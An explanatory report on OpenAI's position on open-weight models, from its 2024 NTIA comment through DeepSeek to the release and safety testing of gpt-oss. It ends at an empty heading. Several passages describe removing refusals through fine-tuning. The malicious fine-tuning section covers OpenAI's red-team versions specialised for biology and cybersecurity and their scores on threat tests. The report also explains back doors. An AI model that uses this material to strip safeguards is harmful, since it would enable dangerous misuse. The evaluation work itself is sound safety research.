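# OpenAI's position on open-weight models, from its 2024 NTIA comment to gpt-oss

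## What did OpenAI tell the US government about open-weight models in 2024?

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, was studying whether the government should restrict open-weight models. These are AI models, such as some from Meta, Google and Mistral, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In a comment to the NTIA, OpenAI (2024) said there is a place both for open-weight models and for models whose developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. It also said that developers of the most expensive models should test them for catastrophic risk before either kind of release. OpenAI has released models both ways. It published its language model GPT-2 in full in 2019, offered its later flagship models only through its own services, and released two open-weight language models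 named gpt-oss in August 2025.

### Weights, APIs and safeguards

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer shows the model vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without the developer.

Open-weight models differ from open-source ones in that their developers usually keep back the training data and training code. Open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to study and rebuild it. With the weights alone, people can use and alter a model but learn little about how it was made. The boundary between the two was unsettled in early 2024, when the Open Source Initiative, in *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, described its work towards an agreed definition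 of open-source AI as still under way.

When a developer releases a model through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send text and get text back, and the developer can monitor how they use the model and cut off their access.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change what it does or how well it does it. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch, and it can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through an API, where they can inspect the data customers supply.

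Downloaded weights do not include system-level safeguards such as monitoring, input and output filters, and account bans. The developer also cannot recall the weights. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA gave the example of Mistral, which released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

### What NTIA wanted to know

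President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 instructed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public, through NTIA, about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and then to report to the president. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful across many contexts, and performs strongly, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

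NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in February 2024 and gave the public 30 days to respond. It asked nine numbered questions, most with several parts. NTIA wanted to know how to define "open", how long open models take to match closed ones, how their risks and benefits compare, and whether anyone can regain control of weights after their release. It also asked about voluntary and mandatory rules. In question 8b, it asked whether the amount of computation used in training, such as the order's cutoff of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, is a useful long-term measure of risk.

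### OpenAI's case from its own history

OpenAI filed its comment with NTIA on 27 March 2024. The comment began with OpenAI's own release decisions and did not go through NTIA's questions by number.

The first concerned GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared it might help people write phishing emails, so it published the model in stages, from a version with 124 million parameters in early 2019 to the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI looked for misuse between stages and told NTIA that seeing no significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full model.

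The 2019 record is somewhat mixed. When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Several outside researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during the staged release, according to CSET, a security and technology research center at Georgetown University. Staging gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse, but it's hard to see how it could have kept the model from a determined group for much longer. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but doubted that it deserved so much fanfare.

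OpenAI changed course with GPT-3 in 2020 and offered the model only through an API. Its comment to NTIA quotes two of the reasons it gave at the time. Selling access paid for research, and an API let the company respond to misuse it had failed to predict, whereas with published weights "access cannot be adjusted". The original announcement (OpenAI, 2020) also gave a third reason, that the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights. The 2024 comment omits this reason, which was always going to weaken as hardware improved and models shrank. To control use of the API, according to the announcement, OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live and promised to cut off spam, harassment and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns).

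The comment's most concrete evidence came from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published six weeks earlier. The report describes how OpenAI worked with Microsoft to find five hacking groups among its users and closed their accounts. Two of the groups had ties to China, and the others to Iran, North Korea and Russia. They had used OpenAI's models to translate papers, debug code, draft text for phishing and research ways to hide malware. OpenAI told NTIA that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without the company ever knowing.

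This is plainly right about control, but it is weak evidence about harm, because OpenAI itself found that its models gave the hackers only "limited, incremental" help beyond tools that anyone could already get. NTIA later used the same example to argue that keeping weights private does not keep adversaries away, since the groups had chosen closed models when open ones were available. Closing an account does not end the threat either, because threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform", as OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

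OpenAI also credited open-weight releases with helping academics study the internals of models, letting people run AI on their own devices and allowing creative modification. It pointed to models it had published itself, such as Whisper and CLIP. It concluded that open weights and API access are both tools for achieving beneficial AI, and that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both".

### The proposed rule

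OpenAI said that if a model costs "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" to create, its developer should assess whether it could contribute to a catastrophe. If the risk is high, the developer should put protections in place before releasing it, whether as weights or through an API. OpenAI reasoned that models this expensive will probably be the most capable ones, and that testing adds only a small fraction to their cost.

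OpenAI said cheaper models should not face this expectation. It thought they were much less likely to be dangerous, even allowing for likely advances in fine-tuning, and it worried that testing could use a substantial part of a small developer's budget and discourage competition.

OpenAI offered its own method as an example of how to do the assessment. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated its models in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and autonomy, meaning the ability to act, spread or improve without human help. Each area had four levels. The table below gives the definitions for CBRN threats as an example, and its right-hand column shows what OpenAI allowed itself to do with a model that still scored at each level once protections were in place.

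| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help about as much as a textbook or search engine | Deploy it |
| Medium | Give experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Deploy it |
| High | Help an expert create a new threat, or someone with basic training create a threat | Develop it further, but not deploy it |
| Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone create a known one | Neither deploy it nor develop it further, except to make it safer |

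The chief executive, or someone they designated, made the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group advised them, and the board could overrule the decision.

For open-weight models, OpenAI added that testers should try a reasonable range of the modifications a malicious user could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. OpenAI had already promised in the framework to run its evaluations on versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse, and the "malicious fine-tuning" tests it ran on gpt-oss in 2025 stem from that commitment. It also said that developers of open models may be unable to rely on system-level safeguards, because a user who has the weights can often remove those safeguards.

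The second point matters more than OpenAI suggested, because the framework's limits apply to the score after protections, and the protections it lists include refusals and restricting deployment to trusted users. A model that scores High without protections might score Medium behind an API with monitoring and bans, and so be fit for release, but it would probably stay at High as a download. The same rule is therefore much stricter for open weights once a model is dangerous enough to need protections. OpenAI said the difference had "limited consequences" in 2024, since even its best models did not rate as especially risky.

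If a future model did pose a severe risk, OpenAI wanted society to have stronger defences. It expected today's frontier capabilities to spread widely in the end, whatever any one company decided, so it wanted governments to prepare. Operators of critical infrastructure could get early access to new models and use them to fix their own weaknesses. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and health agencies could get better at spotting new outbreaks. A developer who found a severe risk could warn the people affected and limit API access for a while, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the maker has patched it. The analogy is loose, because a software company can often patch a flaw in weeks, while rebuilding public health surveillance takes years. OpenAI did not say how long a developer should wait or who would decide that the defences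 were ready.

### Does cost track danger?

The cost line is the most original part of the comment and also the easiest to attack. One advantage is that a developer knows its budget before training starts, while a dangerous ability may come to light only afterwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that thresholds based on computing power, the largest part of such a budget, are objective and measurable and let a regulator step in early. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk. Compute predicts capability only roughly, and capability predicts risk only roughly. The paper advises against using a compute threshold to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

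OpenAI's proposal follows that advice for models above the cost threshold, because a high cost only triggers an assessment. But models below the threshold are released with no expectation that anyone will assess them for catastrophic risk, so the proxy in effect determines the outcome, contrary to the advice.

How much this matters depends on how fast cheap models improve. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks at about a ninth of the size. It also pointed to biological design tools with only hundreds of millions of parameters. A threshold set in dollars has the same problem as one set by size. If, for illustration, the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that costs $200 million now would cost $25 million in three years, well under OpenAI's threshold but just as dangerous. OpenAI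 qualified its view of cheap models as based on "current evidence", but it proposed no way to change the threshold.

The value of the testing also depends on how the results are interpreted. OpenAI told NTIA that its study of GPT-4 and biological weapons had concluded the model "poses no significant marginal risk". The study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), more cautiously reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. That is weaker than a finding of no significant risk, and under the proposed rule, the company that wants to release the model interprets the results.

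### What the comment left out

OpenAI wrote that developers "should" assess expensive models. It did not say whether a law should require this, who would check the assessments, or what would happen to a company that skipped them. It strongly supported the "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach" of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body set up to test models, and asked that any policy stay flexible. Its recommendation on assessments can be read as either an industry norm or a first draft of a statute.

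OpenAI barely touched on China either, and never named it. Its closest reference was to "countries of concern to the United States", in a passage about computing power spreading around the world. This is striking given what OpenAI would say about Chinese models from 2025 on, and the argument was available at the time. *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (Castro, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, warned that if Washington restricted American open models, other nations, "including China, would fill that void".

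Castro opposed restrictions altogether. He compared open models to strong encryption, which the US government tried to keep from foreign buyers in the 1990s. Officials investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had published the encryption program PGP in 1991, and eventually dropped the case. Castro said they concluded that the controls hurt American businesses and did nothing to stop criminals. He wanted regulators to deal with specific dangerous uses of AI, and saw no evidence that models above a given computing threshold pose new risks. The analogy supports his point about enforcement, since weights can be copied as easily as code, but it doesn't show that a future model could do no more damage than an encryption program.

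Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), from a group of 21 signatories led by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, took a different approach. It urged the government to consider marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines. Measuring it involves identifying the threat, existing attacks and defences, the evidence that open models increase the risk, how well society can cope with the increase, and the remaining uncertainties. The group reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found persuasive evidence of marginal risk for only one, AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Its own preliminary analysis of fake intimate images of real people also found considerable risk, but the group found that the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws was low.

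These findings are awkward for OpenAI's rule, because people were making such images with small, cheap models that the rule would not cover. OpenAI could fairly answer that it was writing about catastrophes. Still, in 2024 the best-documented harms of open weights came from models below its cost threshold, and the harms of models above it were mostly uncertain.

### NTIA's answer

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. It recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It adopted marginal risk as its test and made the test stricter by also asking what risk a future open model would add to that of the open models already in circulation.

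NTIA proposed a cycle of monitoring instead of restrictions. The government should collect evidence through research and audits of leading models, which it could make compulsory where appropriate. NTIA wanted to include closed models because their current capabilities are a good indication of what open models will be able to do later. The government should then evaluate the evidence against thresholds set in advance for each risk, and track the "policymaking runway", the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. If a threshold is crossed and the added risks substantially outweigh the benefits, the government should restrict access to models or act in some other way. In one example, an AI model enables someone with a specialised master's degree to build a weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restriction. Officials would then consider restricting either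 that class of models or the materials.

OpenAI had used a dollar figure to identify models that deserve a closer look. NTIA accepted the amount of computation used in training as a first step, but also wanted to consider other factors, including the training data, the range of tasks a model can do and its measured abilities. It also recommended criteria for choosing which models should be tested before release. But it acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous weights were public.

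## Why did OpenAI return to open weights in 2025?

OpenAI changed course after DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, gave away a model that performed about as well as the ones OpenAI was selling. Within weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed a new approach to open models. OpenAI had not named China in its 2024 comment to NTIA, but by August 2025 it was presenting its open-weight models as a way to win other countries over to "democratic AI", its term for AI built in the United States and allied democracies. That argument has some merit, but it came after the commercial pressure and explains the details of the release less well than that pressure does.

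### DeepSeek and the "wrong side of history"

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, and let anyone download its weights. DeepSeek's app rose quickly to the top of Apple's US App Store. *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (Gordon, 2025) reports that American technology stocks slumped. In testimony to a House subcommittee that April, Stoyanovich (2025) said DeepSeek's models performed about as well as leading American ones but took far less hardware and power to build.

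One of OpenAI's first responses was to accuse DeepSeek of distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Developers often do this to get a model small enough for a phone, as Fortune (2025) explained on 29 January, but using OpenAI's outputs to build a rival would breach its terms of service. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had done so. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) described indications that DeepSeek may have used outputs from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, to begin training R1. It also quoted a January statement in which OpenAI called it "critically important" to work with the US government to protect the most capable models from "adversaries and competitors".

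If DeepSeek did copy o1, OpenAI keeping the weights private did not prevent it. Distillation requires only a model's answers, which OpenAI sells through its API, though it can ban accounts it suspects of distillation.

On 31 January, Altman answered questions on Reddit in a session covered by Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Asked about releasing model weights, he replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that it was not the company's highest priority. So at the end of January Altman wanted a different strategy, but OpenAI had announced no plan. He did not mention China or democracy in his reply.

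### What OpenAI asked the White House to do

On 13 March OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent 15 pages of proposals to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He warned that building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure was risky because the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could compel the company to manipulate them to cause harm. He also wrote that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data.

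Several readers took this as a call to ban DeepSeek. TechRadar ran the headline *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*, and the Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) called OpenAI's position protectionism in "democratic garb", following the campaigns against Huawei and TikTok.

Lehane's request was narrower. He wanted the federal government to evaluate foreign models for malign influence and for back doors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. He also listed security requirements that "could" apply to data centres in friendly countries, including a ban on Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips, and on "models that violate user privacy and create security risks".

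The list was part of a plan to revise a Biden-era export rule that sorted countries into three tiers. OpenAI wanted to put more countries in the top tier if they committed to democratic AI principles, and in return wanted their data centres to meet the security requirements. Lehane also proposed global bans on "CCP-aligned AI infrastructure", again giving Huawei chips as the example. None of the filing's proposals would have stopped someone from downloading R1 to their own laptop.

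It is less clear whether the data-centre ban would have covered downloaded weights. *Techstrong.ai*'s report, *OpenAI, Labeling DeepSeek ‘State-Subsidized,’ Calls for Ban*, noted that OpenAI had not specified whether it meant DeepSeek's open models, its API or both. The difference matters because, as Stoyanovich told Congress, Microsoft was already offering DeepSeek's models on its cloud. Someone who uses R1 there sends their data to Microsoft. Lehane's privacy complaint applies to DeepSeek's app and API, but not to a copy of the weights on someone else's server. A narrow reading of the ban would allow such copies, while a broad one would exclude every Chinese model.

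In *OpenAI #11*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that DeepSeek cannot alter an open model once someone has downloaded it, or take data from people who run their own copy. He called the parallel with Huawei "disingenuous at best".

Mowshowitz is right about the file on the user's disk. The best counterargument is that DeepSeek could train something harmful into the weights before publishing them, and that a business built on R1 will probably want R2. That makes Lehane's request to test for back doors reasonable. But a fixed file is much easier to test than a service that its owner can change at any time, so downloaded weights carry less risk of manipulation than DeepSeek's API. Lehane did not distinguish between the two in his warning about DeepSeek.

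Mowshowitz also relayed a defence of the filing from John Pressman, who pointed out that the administration had asked how America could get and stay ahead in AI. A company answering that question will naturally talk about beating China. OpenAI did use the theme often. Lehane also cited Chinese competition as a reason to override state AI laws, let American companies train on copyrighted material and build more data centres.

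OpenAI's March 2025 filing gave open models two sentences, in the section on export controls. In its August post on gpt-oss, OpenAI quoted one of them as evidence that support for open models had been "a consistent theme in our work". The quotation is accurate, and the filing does say that "whether AI should be open or closed source is a false choice" and that the country needs both. The web summary that OpenAI (2025) published the same day omits those words. Support for both kinds of release does go back to the 2024 comment, but it was a minor point in the March filing. Mowshowitz dismissed it as a "deeply cynical symbolic gesture". He may have been right about the cynicism, but OpenAI announced an open-weight model less than three weeks after the filing.

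### From announcement to release

On 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model within several months. The same day, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that for democratic AI to prevail, "we need to strike a balance between open and closed models". He said open models would spread democratic principles to developers around the world, while closed ones had safeguards that "protect America's strategic advantage and prevent misuse".

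Altman then postponed the release twice. In June he said it would come later in the summer, and in July he said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were out.

On 23 July the White House published its plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It called for "leading open models founded on American values" and said open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers. To support open models, it proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also gave NTIA, which had spent much of 2024 considering whether the government should restrict open weights, the job of helping to promote their use among small and medium-sized businesses. The plan directed the Center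 for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to study whether leading Chinese models repeat CCP talking points and censorship.

The plan can't have caused the decision, which OpenAI had made almost four months earlier, but it helped the company present the release. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, it said they were "designed to meet that moment". Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values".

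### The case for democratic AI

OpenAI published its argument that day in a post, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), and much of it again in a newsletter, OpenAI Global Affairs' *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

- The country whose models are most widely adopted shapes the standards that others follow.
- When many developers use the same tools, each improvement benefits all of them, as with Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the world's servers.
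- Adoption is a form of soft power, because people who choose American models are choosing an ecosystem with democratic norms.
- Strong American open models will therefore give "swing states", countries that could go either way, a reason to build on democratic AI.

The claim about standards is believable for technical habits, because developers who have built their software around one family of models have some reason to stay with it. But OpenAI gave no example of a country shaping a standard this way, and an open technology doesn't reliably favour the country it came from. RISC-V, an open chip architecture, began at the University of California, Berkeley, but Gordon reported that Chinese officials now back it as China tries to make its own chips and depend less on supplies that Washington can cut off. A House committee recommended a study of the risks.

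Linux is a weak analogy for an open-weight model. Programmers can read its source code and send in corrections, which its maintainers merge into a common version. Its licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to make the source available. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such requirement, and did not release the training data. If a law firm and a hospital each fine-tune gpt-oss, they end up with two separate models, and neither has to share anything with the other or with OpenAI.

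James Landay of Stanford made a similar complaint in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, published in August 2026. He thought both American and Chinese labs were far from offering models that others could trust, improve and build on. Developers do share the software around a model, such as programs that make it run faster, but much of it works just as well with Chinese models. The newsletter also cited a Harvard estimate that open-source software is worth nearly $9 trillion to its users. That estimate covers software that people can rebuild, so it is of little use for valuing weights.

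The soft-power premise has better support. Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly of OpenAI's board, told a conference in July 2025 that releasing open models can "buy a lot of goodwill". She said the previous couple of years had shown how much soft power was available to organisations that give technology away. But people can feel goodwill towards a developer without adopting its country's political values. In the March filing, Lehane listed preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens as one of the principles of democratic AI. A government that downloads gpt-oss can fine-tune it to censor or to write propaganda, and OpenAI can't stop it. If the government used an API, OpenAI could at least close the account, as it argued to NTIA in 2024.

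Training does build some values into a model's weights, affecting how it answers questions about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square massacre, and many users will never change the defaults. This is probably the strongest version of OpenAI's argument, and it is also why the White House wanted Chinese models tested for political bias. The argument supports the modest claim that people who use American models unmodified will see fewer answers shaped by Chinese censorship, but it doesn't show that a country running those models will become more democratic or side with the United States.

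An open model gives the swing states an incentive only if it compares well with what they can already get. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's open models at the launch and left that to others. Start-ups that used open models were mostly building on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Interconnects' *The White House’s Plan for Open Models*, a commentary on the Action Plan. A ministry can also run gpt-oss for one job and Qwen for another, so a country doesn't have to choose between them.

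OpenAI made the more practical point that countries whose laws keep sensitive data at home may be unable to use an American API. Before August 2025, OpenAI had no current open-weight language model to offer them, while Chinese developers had several. OpenAI said it would supply gpt-oss through OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping governments build AI infrastructure. This is a good reason to publish weights, whether or not a company is interested in geopolitics.

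### Protecting technology while giving it away

This is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had said in January about protecting American technology. Goldman reported that OpenAI had previously cited the risk of Chinese firms using its technology to improve their own models as one reason it could not release open ones. In a single section of the March filing, Lehane wanted China and countries aligned with it "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems" and also wanted open models readily available to developers elsewhere. Nobody can do both with the same model, because once the weights are online, developers in China can download them as easily as developers anywhere else. Under Apache 2.0, a Chinese company may also alter gpt-oss and sell the result.

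OpenAI resolved this conflict by releasing some of its technology and keeping the rest private. The January statement was about the "most capable" models, and gpt-oss was not one of those. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said OpenAI had trained gpt-oss using only publicly known architectural components. Aleksa Gordic, formerly of Google DeepMind, thought this was the best a company could do to be useful to the public without endangering its core business.

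This resolves the contradiction over secrets but weakens the geopolitical case. gpt-oss had to be better than the free Chinese models to win over undecided countries, but it also had to be a model that Chinese developers could have without eroding America's lead. A model may be able to meet both conditions, but the range is narrow and shrinks as Chinese models improve. Naveen Rao of Databricks, a data and AI company, told Goldman in April that OpenAI was "talking out of both sides", warning that open models were dangerous while trying to win over the people who build with them.

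### The commercial explanation

Rao thought OpenAI changed course mostly for commercial reasons. A bank may not want customer data to leave its own servers, and a manufacturer may want AI in factory machines with no internet connection. OpenAI could not sell an API to either of them. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, added that an open model would let OpenAI offer large customers a complete package, as Google does by selling access to Gemini and giving away its smaller Gemma models. Rao was not neutral, because Databricks makes money when companies customise models, but the newsletter similarly said that "certain segments of the market" would find open weights more accessible.

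OpenAI also had an American rival in Meta, then the leading Western developer of open models. Meta's licence for Llama restricted services with more than 700 million monthly users. Altman promised on X that OpenAI would not do "anything silly" like that.

Chinese companies had equally ordinary motives for releasing open models. Alibaba's executives argued that Qwen brings customers to the company's cloud services. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told analysts that people are naturally curious to try an open model. Toner argued that a leading company has a valuable asset and sells access to it, while companies that can't compete at the frontier publish their models to show how advanced they are. In 2025 OpenAI was still near the front in closed models but was a latecomer to open ones, so it had little to lose by giving one away.

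The commercial explanation is hard to separate from the geopolitical one because the competitor that alarmed OpenAI was Chinese. Lehane told OSTP that R1 showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", which was bad news for OpenAI's sales as well as for American strategy. Still, the details fit the commercial explanation better. Altman expressed regret about the closed approach six weeks before the filing, without appealing to democracy. When OpenAI then released the model, it kept its best techniques private, put no limit on Chinese use and avoided comparing the model with those it was supposed to displace. Lehane and Altman may well have believed the democratic argument too, but it seems to have had little influence on the product.

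The most direct evidence of how Altman had thought about open models in private is an email he sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2026). It became public through *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, which led to the unsealing of thousands of pages of evidence (Sources, *20 revelations from Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Altman proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had just published the image generator Stable Diffusion. Altman wrote that the release would help deter other developers from publishing models of comparable strength and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

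The email shows that in 2022 Altman presented open release to the board as a way to hold back competitors. GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, so OpenAI would have been releasing a model it had already surpassed. One could read the line about discouraging similar releases as a safety argument, since it would mean fewer powerful open models from less careful developers, but the line about money is harder to read that way. OpenAI mentioned neither effect when it listed the benefits of open weights in its 2024 comment to NTIA.

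Altman's 2022 email cannot show why OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025. OpenAI never released the model he described, and by 2025 the plan would have made little sense, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had all published strong models and did not need to persuade anyone to fund a first attempt. A free model from OpenAI might still have taken users from them or discouraged a smaller start-up, but we cannot tell from the email whether Altman had that in mind.

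## How did OpenAI judge that gpt-oss was safe to release?

OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be dangerous and found that it still fell short of the company's own danger threshold, and that Chinese open-weight models could already do most of what it could. That was a reasonable basis for releasing the two gpt-oss models in August 2025. The same tests would make a weaker general rule for releasing models, because OpenAI has not published the scores that mark its threshold, and the comparison gets easier to pass whenever another company releases a better open model.

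### What OpenAI released

Both models are reasoning models that read and write only text. They use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits most of the network into small parts and runs only a few of them for each token, or fragment of text. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them per token and fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one has 20.9 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion per token and needs 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

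OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), said gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini, one of the company's smaller paid models, at competition coding, general problem solving and tool use. The model card, published the same day, more modestly placed it above the older o3-mini and close to o4-mini. On a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 81.3% and gpt-oss-20b 75.7%, compared with 80.7% for o3-mini and 85.2% for o4-mini. Neither gpt-oss model is reliable on facts without web access. On short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered wrongly 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 91%, compared with 75% for o4-mini.

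OpenAI published the models' weights and tokenizer, along with sample code for running the models. It withheld the training data, the training code and the versions it had fine-tuned for its safety tests.

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost a little over $6 million at an illustrative $3 an hour, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. OpenAI assessed the model's catastrophic risks under its own rules, even though its 2024 proposal might not have called for an assessment of a model that cost so much less than "hundreds of millions of dollars" to train.

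### The revised Preparedness Framework

OpenAI had rewritten those rules in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium levels and tracked three kinds of capability. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and listed nuclear and radiological threats for further research.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
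| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

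Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a Critical model, it must also have such safeguards during development. As before, the company's leadership decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

Few safeguards still work after someone downloads a model, so in practice gpt-oss had to score below High. The default model did so in all three categories. This is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because a low score can result from refusals. On a test about creating biological threats, where experts scored about 20%, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI needed to know how the model would score once someone had removed the refusals.

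### Malicious fine-tuning

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to judge whether gpt-oss was safe to release by playing the part of an attacker. The imagined attacker was skilled and had at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI used its own training system to produce a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused requests, and then versions specialised for biology and cybersecurity.

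The team trained the biology version to answer questions using a web browser. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The team did not fine-tune a version for self-improvement, because it thought gpt-oss was far from High capability in that area and that a little extra training would not be enough to reach it.

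It compared the results with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The main biology results were as follows:

| Test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | The fine-tuned model beat the experts |
| Obscure laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Every model scored between the two |
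| Errors in published lab procedures | 42% for the median expert | Every model scored lower |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Every model scored lower |

The models knew a lot of biology but were worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. That is reassuring because novices need this kind of help.

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The specialised model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model broke through any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

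The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models had not reached High, partly because they generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On four tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI reported that in SecureBio's wider evaluation, which included manual testing, the fine-tuned model was less reliable than o3 and its answers had less depth.

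OpenAI also found that gpt-oss added little to the open models people already had. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the Chinese models came close. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat DeepSeek's model by about three to five points on SecureBio's tests, and it was clearly ahead of all three Chinese models on errors in unpublished procedures. But the team had not fine-tuned the Chinese models, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of new biological risk. In their later conference version (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), they called the net new harm "limited".

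### Did OpenAI follow its 2024 advice?

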